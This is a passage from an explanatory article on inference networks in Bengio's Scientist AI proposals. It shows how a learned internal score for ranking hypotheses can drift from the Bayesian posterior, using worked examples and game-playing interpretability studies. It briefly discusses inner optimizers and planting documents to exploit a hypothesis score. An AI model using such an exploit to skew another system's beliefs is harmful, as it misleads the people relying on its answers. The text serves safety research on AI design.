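# Learned scores for ranking hypotheses inside inference networks, and how they diverge from the Bayesian posterior

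## Posteriors, inference networks and the Scientist AI proposal

Bayesian inference is a method for working out how strongly a body of data supports each of several hypotheses. Every hypothesis starts with a prior probability, which expresses how plausible it was before the data came in, and every hypothesis gives the data some probability of occurring, its likelihood. The prior times the likelihood is the posterior weight of the hypothesis. Divide that weight by the sum of the weights of all the hypotheses and the result is the posterior probability. For a hypothesis h and data d,

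P(h | d) = P(h) P(d | h) / Σ P(h′) P(d | h′),

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ under consideration.

An inference network is a neural network that outputs posterior probabilities, or samples from the posterior, directly from the data or from a question about them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants to build highly capable AI around such a network because he thinks a system that only outputs probabilities does not need goals of its own. Exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for most interesting problems, so the network has to approximate them. It might search over candidate hypotheses internally and rank them by a learned score, which could match the posterior weight during training but diverge from it later.

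### The posterior in a small example

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of wet grass to illustrate inference. In a version with invented numbers, someone finds the lawn wet in the morning and considers three explanations of what happened overnight.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of wet grass | Posterior weight | Posterior probability |
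|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| The sprinkler ran | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Neither (at most some dew) | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.2 |

The weights add up to 0.45, and dividing each by 0.45 gives the last column. Rain and the sprinkler explain the wet grass equally well, so their posteriors differ only because their priors do. A night with neither was twice as probable as a rainy night before anyone looked at the lawn, and is a third as probable as a rainy night afterwards.

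Most questions are about something other than the hypotheses themselves, such as whether the road outside is wet too. Suppose the probability of a wet road is 0.9 if it rained and 0.1 under either of the other accounts. The posterior predictive averages these figures by posterior probability: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Someone who used only the best hypothesis would answer 0.9. This difference is a large part of why averaging appeals to Bengio and his co-authors. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, ordinary training can settle on either, while the average includes the predicted harm, weighted by that theory's posterior probability.

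With three hypotheses, the sum is quick to compute. A fuller account of the night would also have to cover snow, sleet, a leaking hose and all their combinations, and each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases. Thirty such facts give about a billion combinations, and three hundred give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer ever to add up one by one.

Comparing two hypotheses is still easy because the sum cancels. Rain has a weight of 0.27 and the sprinkler 0.09, so rain is three times as probable, however many other hypotheses exist. But a program that can compute the weight of any given hypothesis may still be unable to compute that hypothesis's probability or find the other hypotheses with large weights. Even a single weight can take a lot of computation. If a theory leaves many facts unstated, computing the likelihood of the data requires another sum over the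 possibilities for those facts, and Bengio and colleagues expect this to be the normal case for theories about the real world.

### Paying for inference in advance

The traditional way to avoid computing the sum is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The program starts at some hypothesis, proposes a random change to it, and then moves or stays according to a rule that needs only the ratio of the two weights. In the long run, the share of time it spends at each hypothesis equals that hypothesis's posterior probability. This can take a very long time because good hypotheses often come in clusters, called modes, with poor ones in between, and the program may stay in one cluster without ever reaching the next. It also has to run again for each new query.

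Amortized inference uses a lot of compute once, to train an inference network, and each later query then needs only a run of the network. There are two main methods.

In the first, a simulator produces pairs of hypothesis and data. If it generates 10,000 nights from the prior above, about 3,000 are rainy, and 2,700 of those leave wet grass. Another 1,000 have the sprinkler on, and 900 of those leave wet grass. Of the remaining 6,000, 900 also leave wet grass. That makes 4,500 wet mornings, and rain caused 60% of them. A network that sees only the state of the grass, trained with a loss that favours accurate probabilities, should learn to output 0.6 for rain when the grass is wet. It learns this from the frequencies in the simulated data, so nobody has to add up any weights, and the simulator only has to work from cause to effect, which is the easy direction.

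The second recipe needs no examples of correct answers, only a formula for the weight. The network generates hypotheses, and the loss measures how far their generation probabilities are from being proportional to prior times likelihood. In the wet lawn example, training would push the network towards producing "rain" three times as often as "sprinkler". Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, use this recipe. Its weak point is coverage, because training can miss good hypotheses that the network has never generated. Bengio and his co-authors compare the training to a person with poor sight mapping all the world's mountains with an altimeter, who will miss any unvisited peak unless the terrain elsewhere hints at it.

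Both recipes use the prior and the likelihood at a different stage than MCMC does. MCMC computes them for each query, and a longer run will usually improve a bad answer. An inference network is trained on them, directly or through simulated data. Its parameters are fixed at query time, so it answers a new query by generalizing from the queries it trained on, and running it again on the same input does not help. Bengio and his co-authors count this generalization as a possible advantage, since the network may do well on combinations of facts that were not in its training data. But generalization can also introduce unnoticed errors, because the network can produce an answer without multiplying a prior by a likelihood. For hard queries the proposal therefore adds computation at run time, similar to the tree search in the Go program AlphaGo or the written-out reasoning of recent language models.

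It is still unclear how well this approach scales. The authors wrote in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods for inferring theories only in particular domains, and only on theories short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models to handle.

### Scientist AI in its 2025 and 2026 versions

The February 2025 paper proposes a system in which a world model generates theories that explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory is a causal model, made up of statements in ordinary or formal language and a specification of which statements cause which. The world model should generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability, under a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. If two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1024 of the other's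 weight. The inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and estimates the posterior predictive probability of Y given X.

The design separates the world model from the inference machine because rules are usually much shorter than their consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo could become superhuman because it could use the rules to generate as many practice games as it needed. The world model is meant to serve as the rules. Theories sampled from it supply simulated examples for training the inference machine, including examples of situations that are rare in real data. The 2025 design therefore uses the first recipe for its inference machine, with a learned simulator instead of a given one, and the second recipe for its world model.

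The world model also depends on the inference machine. It needs likelihoods to weigh theories, and where these are intractable, Bengio and his co-authors expect the inference machine to estimate them. They note that a theory that is hard to compute with will tend to get too low an estimate of its likelihood, and will lose posterior probability for that reason alone. For large molecules, the system would come to prefer the approximations of chemistry to the equations of quantum physics, although the equations are more accurate and more general. They present this as sensible behaviour when computation is limited, much like what human scientists do, and it probably is. But the weights the system uses in practice would then reflect both how well a theory explains the data and how little computation it takes to use.

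*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the design around a network called the Predictor. The Predictor works with statements in natural language, mathematics or code, each of which is either true or false. The prior P₀ is a distribution over joint assignments of truth values to these statements. Conditioning it on a fixed dataset Dₙ of n observations gives the target posterior, Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ). For a query (x, y), the Predictor outputs Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. The design still includes causal theories, as whether a given causal model holds is another true-or-false variable with a posterior probability.

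Before training, a separate process sorts the data. Direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements enter as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that somebody said something. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. This would enter as the true statement that the Society's FAQ made the claim in 2025. Whether the claim is true remains a latent (unobserved) variable, and the Predictor has to give it a probability. The paper lists requirements for the sorting process but leaves the algorithm to later work.

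The Predictor can answer a query in one pass, or it can take a slower route through a second network, the Explainer. The Explainer proposes a few latent statements that bear on the query, for instance the steps of a proof sketch when the query is a mathematical conjecture. The Predictor supplies truth values for them and then a probability for the answer in the light of those values. After several such rounds the system returns the average, roughly

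Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) Σ Q(y | x, zₖ),

where z₁ to z_K are the K sets of statements with their sampled truth values. This replaces the impossible sum over all latent statements with a small sample, and how good the replacement is depends on what the Explainer proposes. The Explainer also works during training. When a record shows that someone claimed x, it must include "x is true" among the possible explanations, so that training exercises the Predictor on the truth of claims as well as on what people say.

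Both papers describe a design and argue for it. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, is to turn the design into a working system, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

### Probabilities that serve no goal

In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described the aim as completely separating goals from understanding of the world. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned and not merely what a person would say.) He drew a comparison with a very good simulator of the laws of physics, which would predict what happens to people without preferring any outcome and could be trusted for that reason. Today's language models, by contrast, first learn to imitate human text and then to produce answers that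 people approve of. In the abstract of *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, his invited talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, Bengio wants systems that try to understand the world "rather than trying to imitate or please us".

The 2025 paper argues that a posterior estimator should lack goals. On its account, having a goal means arbitrarily favouring one outcome over another when all else is equal. A classifier trained only to maximize the probability it gives to the correct labels makes no such choice, but it would if its designers counted errors on one class double. If every query has exactly one correct probability, a system that outputs that probability has no freedom to favour any outcome.

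The 2026 paper calls such a predictor disinterested and adds a condition on its training. Besides using a loss whose only minimum is the posterior, training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that no signal may reward or select a network for the effects its answers have when deployed. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a system with no incentive to influence what happens next. The 2026 paper defines answers as honest if they depend on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on their own effects. An honest answer can still be wrong, for example because the prior was bad or there was too little data.

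### How would the network find its answer?

The argument from a single correct probability applies in full only to a network that has reached the minimum of its loss. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a real network will not reach it. An imperfect network's behavior depends on the computation it has learned, and knowing the target for its outputs tells us little about that computation.

An inference network could work without considering hypotheses one by one. In the example of the 10,000 nights, the network only needs to map "wet grass" to 0.6. For varied and difficult queries, though, a few hypotheses may have most of the weight, and a network might do well by representing several candidates, comparing them and building its answer from the best. Bengio and his co-authors make a similar distinction in chess, between a network that proposes a move immediately and a program that explicitly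 searches a tree of moves. With internal search, the network would do the program's kind of computation itself, without outside code to direct it.

Such a network should rank its candidates by posterior weight. But computing that weight takes a prior and a likelihood, the likelihood may be intractable, and the first of the two training recipes never gives the network either quantity as a number. A learned internal score that is easier to compute might do just as well on the training queries. The central question about these networks is whether that score would still track the posterior weight on other queries, and much of the safety case for a disinterested predictor depends on the answer.

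The idea that inference networks search internally is a conjecture, and the two design papers do not assume it. The 2026 paper raises the possibility of an inner optimizer, a trained network that itself carries out optimization, as an objection to its safety argument. Its reply is meant to hold whether dangerous errors come from such an optimizer or from ordinary inaccuracy. MCMC, AlphaGo's tree search and the sampling of explanations all run outside the network, in steps that a researcher can inspect. Where a learned evaluator guides the search, researchers can measure the evaluator's errors. Applying such results to search inside a network is an argument by analogy, and it also requires the premise that the network searches.

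## What an internal score is and how it can differ from posterior weight

Suppose an inference network does search internally, so that its activations represent several candidate hypotheses while it processes a query q. The internal score s(h, q) is the number in those activations that determines whether a hypothesis h survives and how much it contributes to the answer. Raising the score makes h more likely to survive or increases its contribution. The network learns how to compute s during training, without anyone specifying a formula.

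The internal score is easy to confuse with three other quantities. The posterior weight has the same value whether or not any network computes it. The training loss measures errors in the network's answers, not in the candidates considered along the way. The training program uses it to adjust the parameters, and it plays no part once training ends. The output probability is what the network returns. It may be about something other than the hypotheses, such as whether the road is wet, and it may combine several candidates with the results of computation that involved no search. Correct outputs are therefore weak evidence that the score is correct.

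How closely the score has to match the posterior weight depends on how it is used. Any increasing function of the posterior weight ranks the candidates correctly. If the score also determines how much each candidate counts, the ratios between scores have to match the ratios between posterior weights. In the wet lawn example, squaring the posterior weights would still rank rain above the sprinkler, but it would turn odds of three to one into nine to one.

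### A score that leaves out the base rates

A machine has stopped, and the cause is one of three faults. The observed symptom has probability 0.2 under fault A, 0.4 under B and 0.8 under C. Each query gives the network the symptom and the base rates of the faults, which serve as the prior. In every training query, the three base rates are equal.

Suppose the network learns to score each fault by its likelihood alone. With base rates of 1/3, the posterior weights are 0.067, 0.133 and 0.267, which normalize to 0.143, 0.286 and 0.571. Dividing the likelihoods by their sum, 1.4, gives the same three numbers, so the normalized score equals the posterior on the training queries.

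Then a query arrives with base rates of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Fault | Likelihood | Base rate | Posterior weight | Posterior probability | Probability from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.804 | 0.143 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.036 | 0.161 | 0.286 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.571 |

The score reverses the order. A is really 22.5 times as probable as C, and the score makes C four times as probable as A. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of the error. With p for the posterior and r for the probabilities from the score, it is

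Σ p ln(p / r) = 1.388 − 0.092 − 0.099 ≈ 1.20 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. On queries like this one, the network's average logarithmic loss would be 1.79, and the exact posterior's would be 0.59.

The training loss is the same under both criteria. Let the score be the likelihood times the base rate raised to a power β, so that β = 1 gives the posterior weight and β = 0 gives the likelihood alone. When the base rates are equal, the extra factor is the same for all three faults and cancels in the division. Every value of β then gives the same answers and the same loss on every training query, so the gradient with respect to β is zero, and adding more queries of the same sort would not change that. β stays where the random starting parameters put it, unless training also penalizes large parameters, which moves β towards zero, the wrong value.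 At β = 1/2, the network would rank the faults correctly on the new query but still give A a probability of only 0.487.

Adding some training queries with unequal base rates would fix this, and anyone designing a diagnostic system would presumably include them. The problem matters more for features that nobody thinks to vary. A network that maps queries straight to probabilities, without search, could make the same mistake. When a network does search, its score also affects which hypotheses it evaluates.

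### Choosing, pruning and weighting

A score can guide the choice of which hypotheses to consider, a choice the Explainer makes in the 2026 design of Bengio and colleagues. If something else supplies the probabilities, as the Predictor does in that design, a poor proposal score only wastes time, provided the good hypotheses eventually turn up. If they don't, accurate weighting cannot make up for their absence. Suppose only two faults in the example can be considered, and the likelihood score selects C and B. Weighting those two correctly gives B a probability of 0.818 and C 0.182, but fault A, whose true probability is 0.804, is left out.

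Pruning removes a candidate already under consideration, often one that is only partly built and therefore harder to score. The right score for a theory with three of its ten statements filled in is the total posterior weight of all the ways to complete it, but computing that total requires the sum the network was supposed to avoid. A learned score has to estimate the total from the partial theory. If the estimate is too low, the search drops the whole branch, and the final answer may not show that the branch existed.

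When the score weights the final answer, its errors directly change the output, as when A gets 0.143 instead of 0.804. But the training loss also reflects these errors directly, if the training queries expose them. A bad proposal or a bad cut affects the loss only through its effect on the answer. A network could use one score for all three jobs or a different one for each.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

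The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Bengio and colleagues discuss Goodhart's law in their 2025 paper as a danger of AI agents, whose planning can magnify a small ambiguity in their instructions. But the law can apply wherever something selects on a proxy measure, including in a system that ranks explanations.

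*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes someone who has a goal G, can observe only a proxy M, and keeps the states where M is above some threshold. For an internal search, G would be the posterior weight, M the internal score, and the states the candidate hypotheses. The paper distinguishes four ways this selection can go wrong, two of which apply to a hypothesis score.

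In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. A candidate with a very high score probably has both a high posterior weight and a large positive error, so on average its weight is lower than its score. This happens with any imperfect score, including an unbiased one, and it gets worse as the search compares more candidates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with drafting basketball players on height alone and calls it the easiest variant to handle, because Bayesian reasoning can lower high scores by the right amount. An inference network might learn a correction that is right for the errors and amount of searching typical in training, but there is no obvious reason for it to stay right elsewhere.

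Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the proxy and the goal are related differently. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two kinds. In one, which they call model insufficiency, the true relationship is the same everywhere, but someone learned a simplified version of it from a limited range. Their machine-learning example is a low-degree polynomial that fits well where the higher-order terms are small and fails where selection makes them large. This variant fits a learned hypothesis score best. In the three-fault example, Bayes' rule held throughout, but the training range was too narrow to reveal one of its factors.

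A search can also have this effect without a new query. Suppose all the theories in training were about equally long, so that scoring by likelihood worked. A deeper search then finds a contrived theory that makes the data twice as likely as its rival does but takes ten more bits to write down. The prior of the 2025 design halves with every bit, so the contrived theory has 1/512 of its rival's posterior weight, yet scoring by likelihood puts it ahead by two to one.

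The other form of extremal Goodhart is a change of regime, where even a correct relationship stops holding past some boundary. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is an anemometer that reads too low above its design limit. Posterior weight is the product of prior and likelihood for every hypothesis, so this form applies only if the score relies on a shortcut. For instance, a score might measure a theory's complexity by its word count and go wrong in mathematics, where a short statement can depend on long definitions.

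Causal Goodhart occurs only when an intervention changes the system. For example, building many windmills where a model predicts strong wind will slow the wind down. Ranking explanations of last night's weather does not change that weather, so this variant cannot occur within a single query. It could matter if deployed answers changed the world and the results became training data, but consequence-invariant training on a fixed dataset excludes that loop.

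Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. The usual example is a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them, though Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story as historically doubtful. Someone could similarly exploit a hypothesis score by planting documents that make a false claim look well supported. The score is protected from this only if the dataset meets the 2026 paper's requirement that nobody has adversarially curated its observations.

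### Evaluators inside game-playing networks

To show that a network has an internal score, a researcher would have to find more than one candidate in its activations, find a quantity that differs between the candidates, and show that changing this quantity changes which candidate the network selects. The studies that come closest all examine game-playing networks.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. This network suggests moves in a single pass, without the tree search that the full engine runs. It is a transformer with 109 million parameters that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. While the network processed a puzzle, they replaced the activations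 of one square at one layer with those from a run on a slightly altered board.

The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered unusually often. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to bring a probability of 50% down to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations, found the second move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters.

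So the network represents a future move and uses it to pick the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, which is what they would call search. In a follow-up, Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that Leela considers several sequences and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. That is closer to search, although considering several sequences is not yet ranking them. And an internal computation need not decide the output. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned priors can override look-ahead in the chess network. ("Priors" here does not mean the P(h) of Bayes' rule.)

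Better evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups studied recurrent networks of the same design, which run several rounds of computation before each move and keep a grid of activations matching the board. The networks learned from reward alone and were given no model of the game to plan with.

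Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on each square's activations to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the activations to force the long one. In the last layer this worked 98.8% of the time for the player's route and 80.6% for a box's. Random vectors of similar size worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively.

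This shows that the plans control behavior. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network seems to form an obvious route, detect that it is blocked, and switch to a longer one, but they describe these examples as suggestive.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of something like an internal score. It analyzes a similar network down to its weights and finds that in 59 of the network's 96 channels, high activation at a square means that a box or the player will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

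The network builds routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, about a square at a time. Where a route runs into a wall, the activation turns negative, and the negative value spreads back along the route and erases it, which prunes the route. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by forcing the negative values to be positive. This stopped the erasure in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and in 48.9% of cases in the channels for imminent moves. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker. Both routes stayed active when the researchers removed the connections between two competing directions. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the activations to a value function, an estimate of how good an action is in a given position.

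That learned value does not represent route length, even though each step reduces the network's reward by 0.1, which makes shorter routes better. The network still usually chooses shorter routes because they connect first. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's starting state so that a 13-square route and a 7-square route were both two squares from completion. The network chose the 13-square route. When they instead left the 13-square route three squares from completion and the 7-square route two, it chose the 7-square route. Like the likelihood score in the three-fault example, the activation works in ordinary cases because the missing factor rarely makes a difference there. Since exposing the omission required editing the hidden state, the result is not evidence that the network often picks long routes in real levels.

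The network also fails on large boards without such editing. It trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and on a zigzag level that can be made any size, it succeeds only up to 15 × 15. On another large level, the researchers could see why such failures happen. The activation fades as the route gets longer, until the two ends no longer meet, so a sound plan loses its score because it is longer than any the training boards required. Multiplying the weights that maintain the activations by 1.2 extended the zigzag limit to 25 × 25.

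Four other networks trained from different random starts had the same kinds of channels and the same competition between routes. These results suggest that training can produce an internal quantity that prunes and selects among candidates but can differ from what the training signal rewards. Applying this to inference networks is still an analogy, because the Sokoban networks learned to pick actions for reward, and their activations rank moves, not explanations. None of them had to return a probability, so they provide no evidence about a score that weights an answer.

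### Networks trained on Bayesian tasks

Nobody appears to have found a separate score for ranking hypotheses inside a network trained for Bayesian inference. Researchers have examined the internals of some small networks of this kind, and from their descriptions, the networks seem to track the posterior directly.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers on tasks with a known exact posterior. In one task, the hypotheses are all the one-to-one pairings of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. The network is given some pairs and predicts the partner of a new input. Its predictions came within about 0.0008 nats of the exact answer. The network doesn't need to rank the hypotheses for this task, because every pairing that fits the observed pairs is equally probable. After ten pairs, the right answer is a probability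 of 1/10 for each unused output, so the network only has to rule out the used ones. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to elimination and step-by-step updating, and exclude general Bayesian model selection.

In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) used even smaller networks, with 4,051 parameters each. The data came from three settings, each with its own symbols, in which a hidden cause with two possible values produces two visible effects. An effect matches its cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the setting. At 0.8, one effect shifts the log-odds of the cause by ln 4, and two that agree shift them by twice that, to a probability of 16/17. In one setting, training left out the inference from both effects to the cause, but the networks still got it approximately right. Their error there was about ten times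 their overall error but far below a random baseline's. Mohammadpour and Franke also found a coordinate inside the networks that tracks the belief about the cause, and changing it altered the predictions as Bayes' rule implies.

In this case, a learned quantity stayed close to the posterior on a kind of inference omitted from training, so divergence is not inevitable. But the omitted inference had close counterparts in the other two settings, and a cause with only two possible values requires no search. These experiments did not test an inference network that chooses among many long theories, which would be a different problem.

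## How more search enlarges errors in the score

A network can keep track of both values of a two-valued hidden cause, but a network that searches has to pick a few candidates out of many. Picking by score leads to the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which the winner tends to be worth less than its score, even if the score is unbiased (right on average). *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

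### The best of many noisy scores

The proof is short. Write vᵢ for the true value of candidate i and Vᵢ for its estimate. Let a be the candidate with the highest estimate and b the one with the highest true value. Then

Vₐ − vₐ ≥ Vₐ − v_b ≥ V_b − v_b.

The left inequality holds because no true value exceeds v_b, and the right one because no estimate exceeds Vₐ. The estimates are unbiased, so V_b − v_b averages zero and the overestimate Vₐ − vₐ averages zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the argument in this form. The argument requires no assumptions about the shape of the error distribution or whether the errors are independent.

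When n candidates all have a true value of zero and their estimates have independent standard normal errors, the average overestimate in the highest score keeps growing with n, but slowly. If F(x) is the probability that one estimate falls below x, the probability that all n do is F(x)ⁿ, and the mean of that distribution is the average overestimate. Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reprints, are 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. The same calculation gives 2.51 for 100 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000.

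The natural scale for scoring hypotheses is the logarithm of the posterior weight, since the logarithms of prior and likelihood add. If a score estimates that logarithm with a typical error of 1 nat, the highest-scoring of ten equally good hypotheses appears to have about 4.7 times its true weight, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 26 times. Dividing by the total over all 1,000 reduces this overestimate, because the other scores contain errors too, but the highest-scoring hypothesis would still get a probability of about 1.5% when its true share is 0.1%.

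The selected option's value is overestimated most when all the options have equal true values. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) simulate three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. The average overestimate is 0.85 when the values are equal and 0.54 at Δ = 1, where the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. At Δ = 3, the overestimate is 0.07 and the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time. (The 2006 article gave an overestimate of 0.22 at Δ = 1 because of an error in the simulation.) The curse is therefore mild when one hypothesis is much better than the rest and strong when many are close together, which is also when a calibrated answer has to spread its probability widely.

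Errors shared by the candidates do less harm. Suppose two equally good options each get an estimate that is too high or too low by one unit, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the larger estimate is too high by half a unit on average. If the errors are always the same, the average overestimate is zero. A score that is too high or too low by the same amount for every hypothesis may therefore be harmless, because the shared error cancels when the network compares or normalizes scores.

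### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a piece of noisy evidence and apply Bayes' rule to it. Suppose the true values of the candidates follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the errors are normal with variance σ². Given a score V, the probability density of the true value v is proportional to

exp[ −(v − m)² / 2τ² − (V − v)² / 2σ² ].

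The exponent is quadratic in v, so this is again a normal distribution, and its mean lies where the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives (V − v)/σ² = (v − m)/τ², and solving for v gives

E(v | V) = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] (V − m).

The best estimate of a candidate's true value is its score moved part of the way towards the mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. If the errors are as large as the real differences between candidates, the estimate keeps half of the score's distance from the mean. If the candidates' true values do not differ, τ is zero and the estimate equals the mean.

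With m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the averages come out as follows.

| Candidates compared | Highest score | True value of that candidate | Overestimate | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

More search finds better candidates here, but it also increases the error in the winner's score by the same amount. Shrinkage does not change the candidates' order, because it multiplies every distance from the mean by the same factor, so the candidate with the highest score is still the best choice. This is also true for other distributions of true values, provided that all candidates share one error distribution whose log density is concave, as the normal's is. Such distributions have light tails, so very large errors are extremely rare.

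*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the curse lies in an overly optimistic estimate and need not involve a bad decision. The excess optimism is less of a problem for an executive who only has to choose between investments than for an inference network, because the estimate is the network's whole output. A network could consistently find the most probable explanation and still report it with far too much confidence.

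The formula does not contain the number of candidates. Once the candidate's own score and the two variances are known, learning that it beat 999 others adds no information about its true value. A network that learns to shrink each score can therefore avoid the curse at any amount of search. But a network could instead learn a cruder correction. If its training searches always compared ten equally good candidates, subtracting 1.54 from the winning score would work just as well in training, but would leave an overestimate of 1.7 in a search over 1,000. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) makes a similar contrast for the results of experiments. A frequentist analysis always needs an explicit model of how the winner was selected, whereas the need for one in a Bayesian analysis is less obvious.

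The Bayesian remedy requires somebody, or some training process, to get the variances right. Ben-Haim objects that it does not specify where the analyst should find the distributions. Suppose a network has learned to halve its scores because the true values and the errors both had a standard deviation of 1 in training (τ = σ = 1). On off-distribution queries, the errors double to σ = 2, so the right factor is now 1/5. The best of 1,000 scores averages 7.25, which the network halves to 3.62, but the candidate's true value averages 1.45.

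*The optimizer's curse* gives hierarchical Bayesian analysis as one remedy, which estimates such variances from the whole set of scores. In this example the variance of the scores rises from 2 to 5, which shows that something has changed. But the variance would also be 5 if the true values had twice the spread and the errors were unchanged, and then the right factor would be 4/5. Distinguishing these two cases requires information beyond the scores, such as an exact computation of a few posterior weights.

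### When the highest score picks the wrong candidate

So far every candidate had the same size of error. If some scores are noisier than others, each needs its own shrinkage factor, and the ranking can change. Suppose the true values again have mean 0 and variance 1. A score of 3 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 shrinks to 2.4, while a score of 4 with an error of standard deviation 2 shrinks to 0.8, so the candidate with the higher score has the lower expected true value.

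A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about Smith and Winkler's article, illustrates this with boxes of gold coins. Nine boxes each held 45 coins, but their labels were off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die and ranged from 36 to 60. A tenth box held 50 coins and was labeled correctly. Anyone who chose by label would take the box marked 60 and get 45 coins instead of 50.

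A search that takes the highest score tends to favour candidates whose scores have larger errors. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, half with errors of standard deviation 0.5 and half with errors of standard deviation 2. The top-scoring candidate in the accurate half has an average score of 3.4 and an average true value of 2.7, compared with 6.8 and 1.4 in the noisy half. The search nearly always picks from the noisy half, and would do about twice as well by ignoring it. In an inference network, the noisy half might be the hypotheses least like those it met in training. If so, a wide search would favour hypotheses whose scores are least reliable, even though those scores are unbiased.

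Rare large errors can do the same even when the candidates do not differ beforehand. Suppose one candidate in 1,000, chosen at random, gets a score 10 units too high. A search over n candidates includes at least one of these with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for 10 candidates, about 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. If the score is a log posterior weight in nats, an error of 10 multiplies a candidate's apparent weight by about 22,000, so the search selects such a candidate whenever it includes one.

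In the table's example, with τ = σ = 1, the top scorer's true value averaged 1.1, 1.8 and 2.3 as the search grew from 10 to 100 to 1,000 candidates. With this error added, the averages are 1.1, 1.6 and 1.0. Expanding the search from 10 to 100 candidates still helps, but expanding it to 1,000 undoes the gain. In a search over 10,000, about ten candidates have this error, and the search in effect chooses only among them.

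Bayes' rule could still handle this case. A score of 4 implies an expected true value of 2, whereas a score of 10 almost certainly contains the large error and implies an expected value of about 0. Above about 6.4, the large error becomes the more likely explanation. The right correction therefore changes the ranking, and a network would have to learn that very high scores are a bad sign. If its training searches compared ten candidates each, only one query in a hundred would give it a chance to learn this. Heavy-tailed errors, of which this is a simple case, also weaken penalties meant to keep a search close to a trusted distribution.

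The contrived theory in the previous section has an error of this kind, because a likelihood score ignores its extra ten bits, or 6.9 nats.

### Deeper search and worse moves in games

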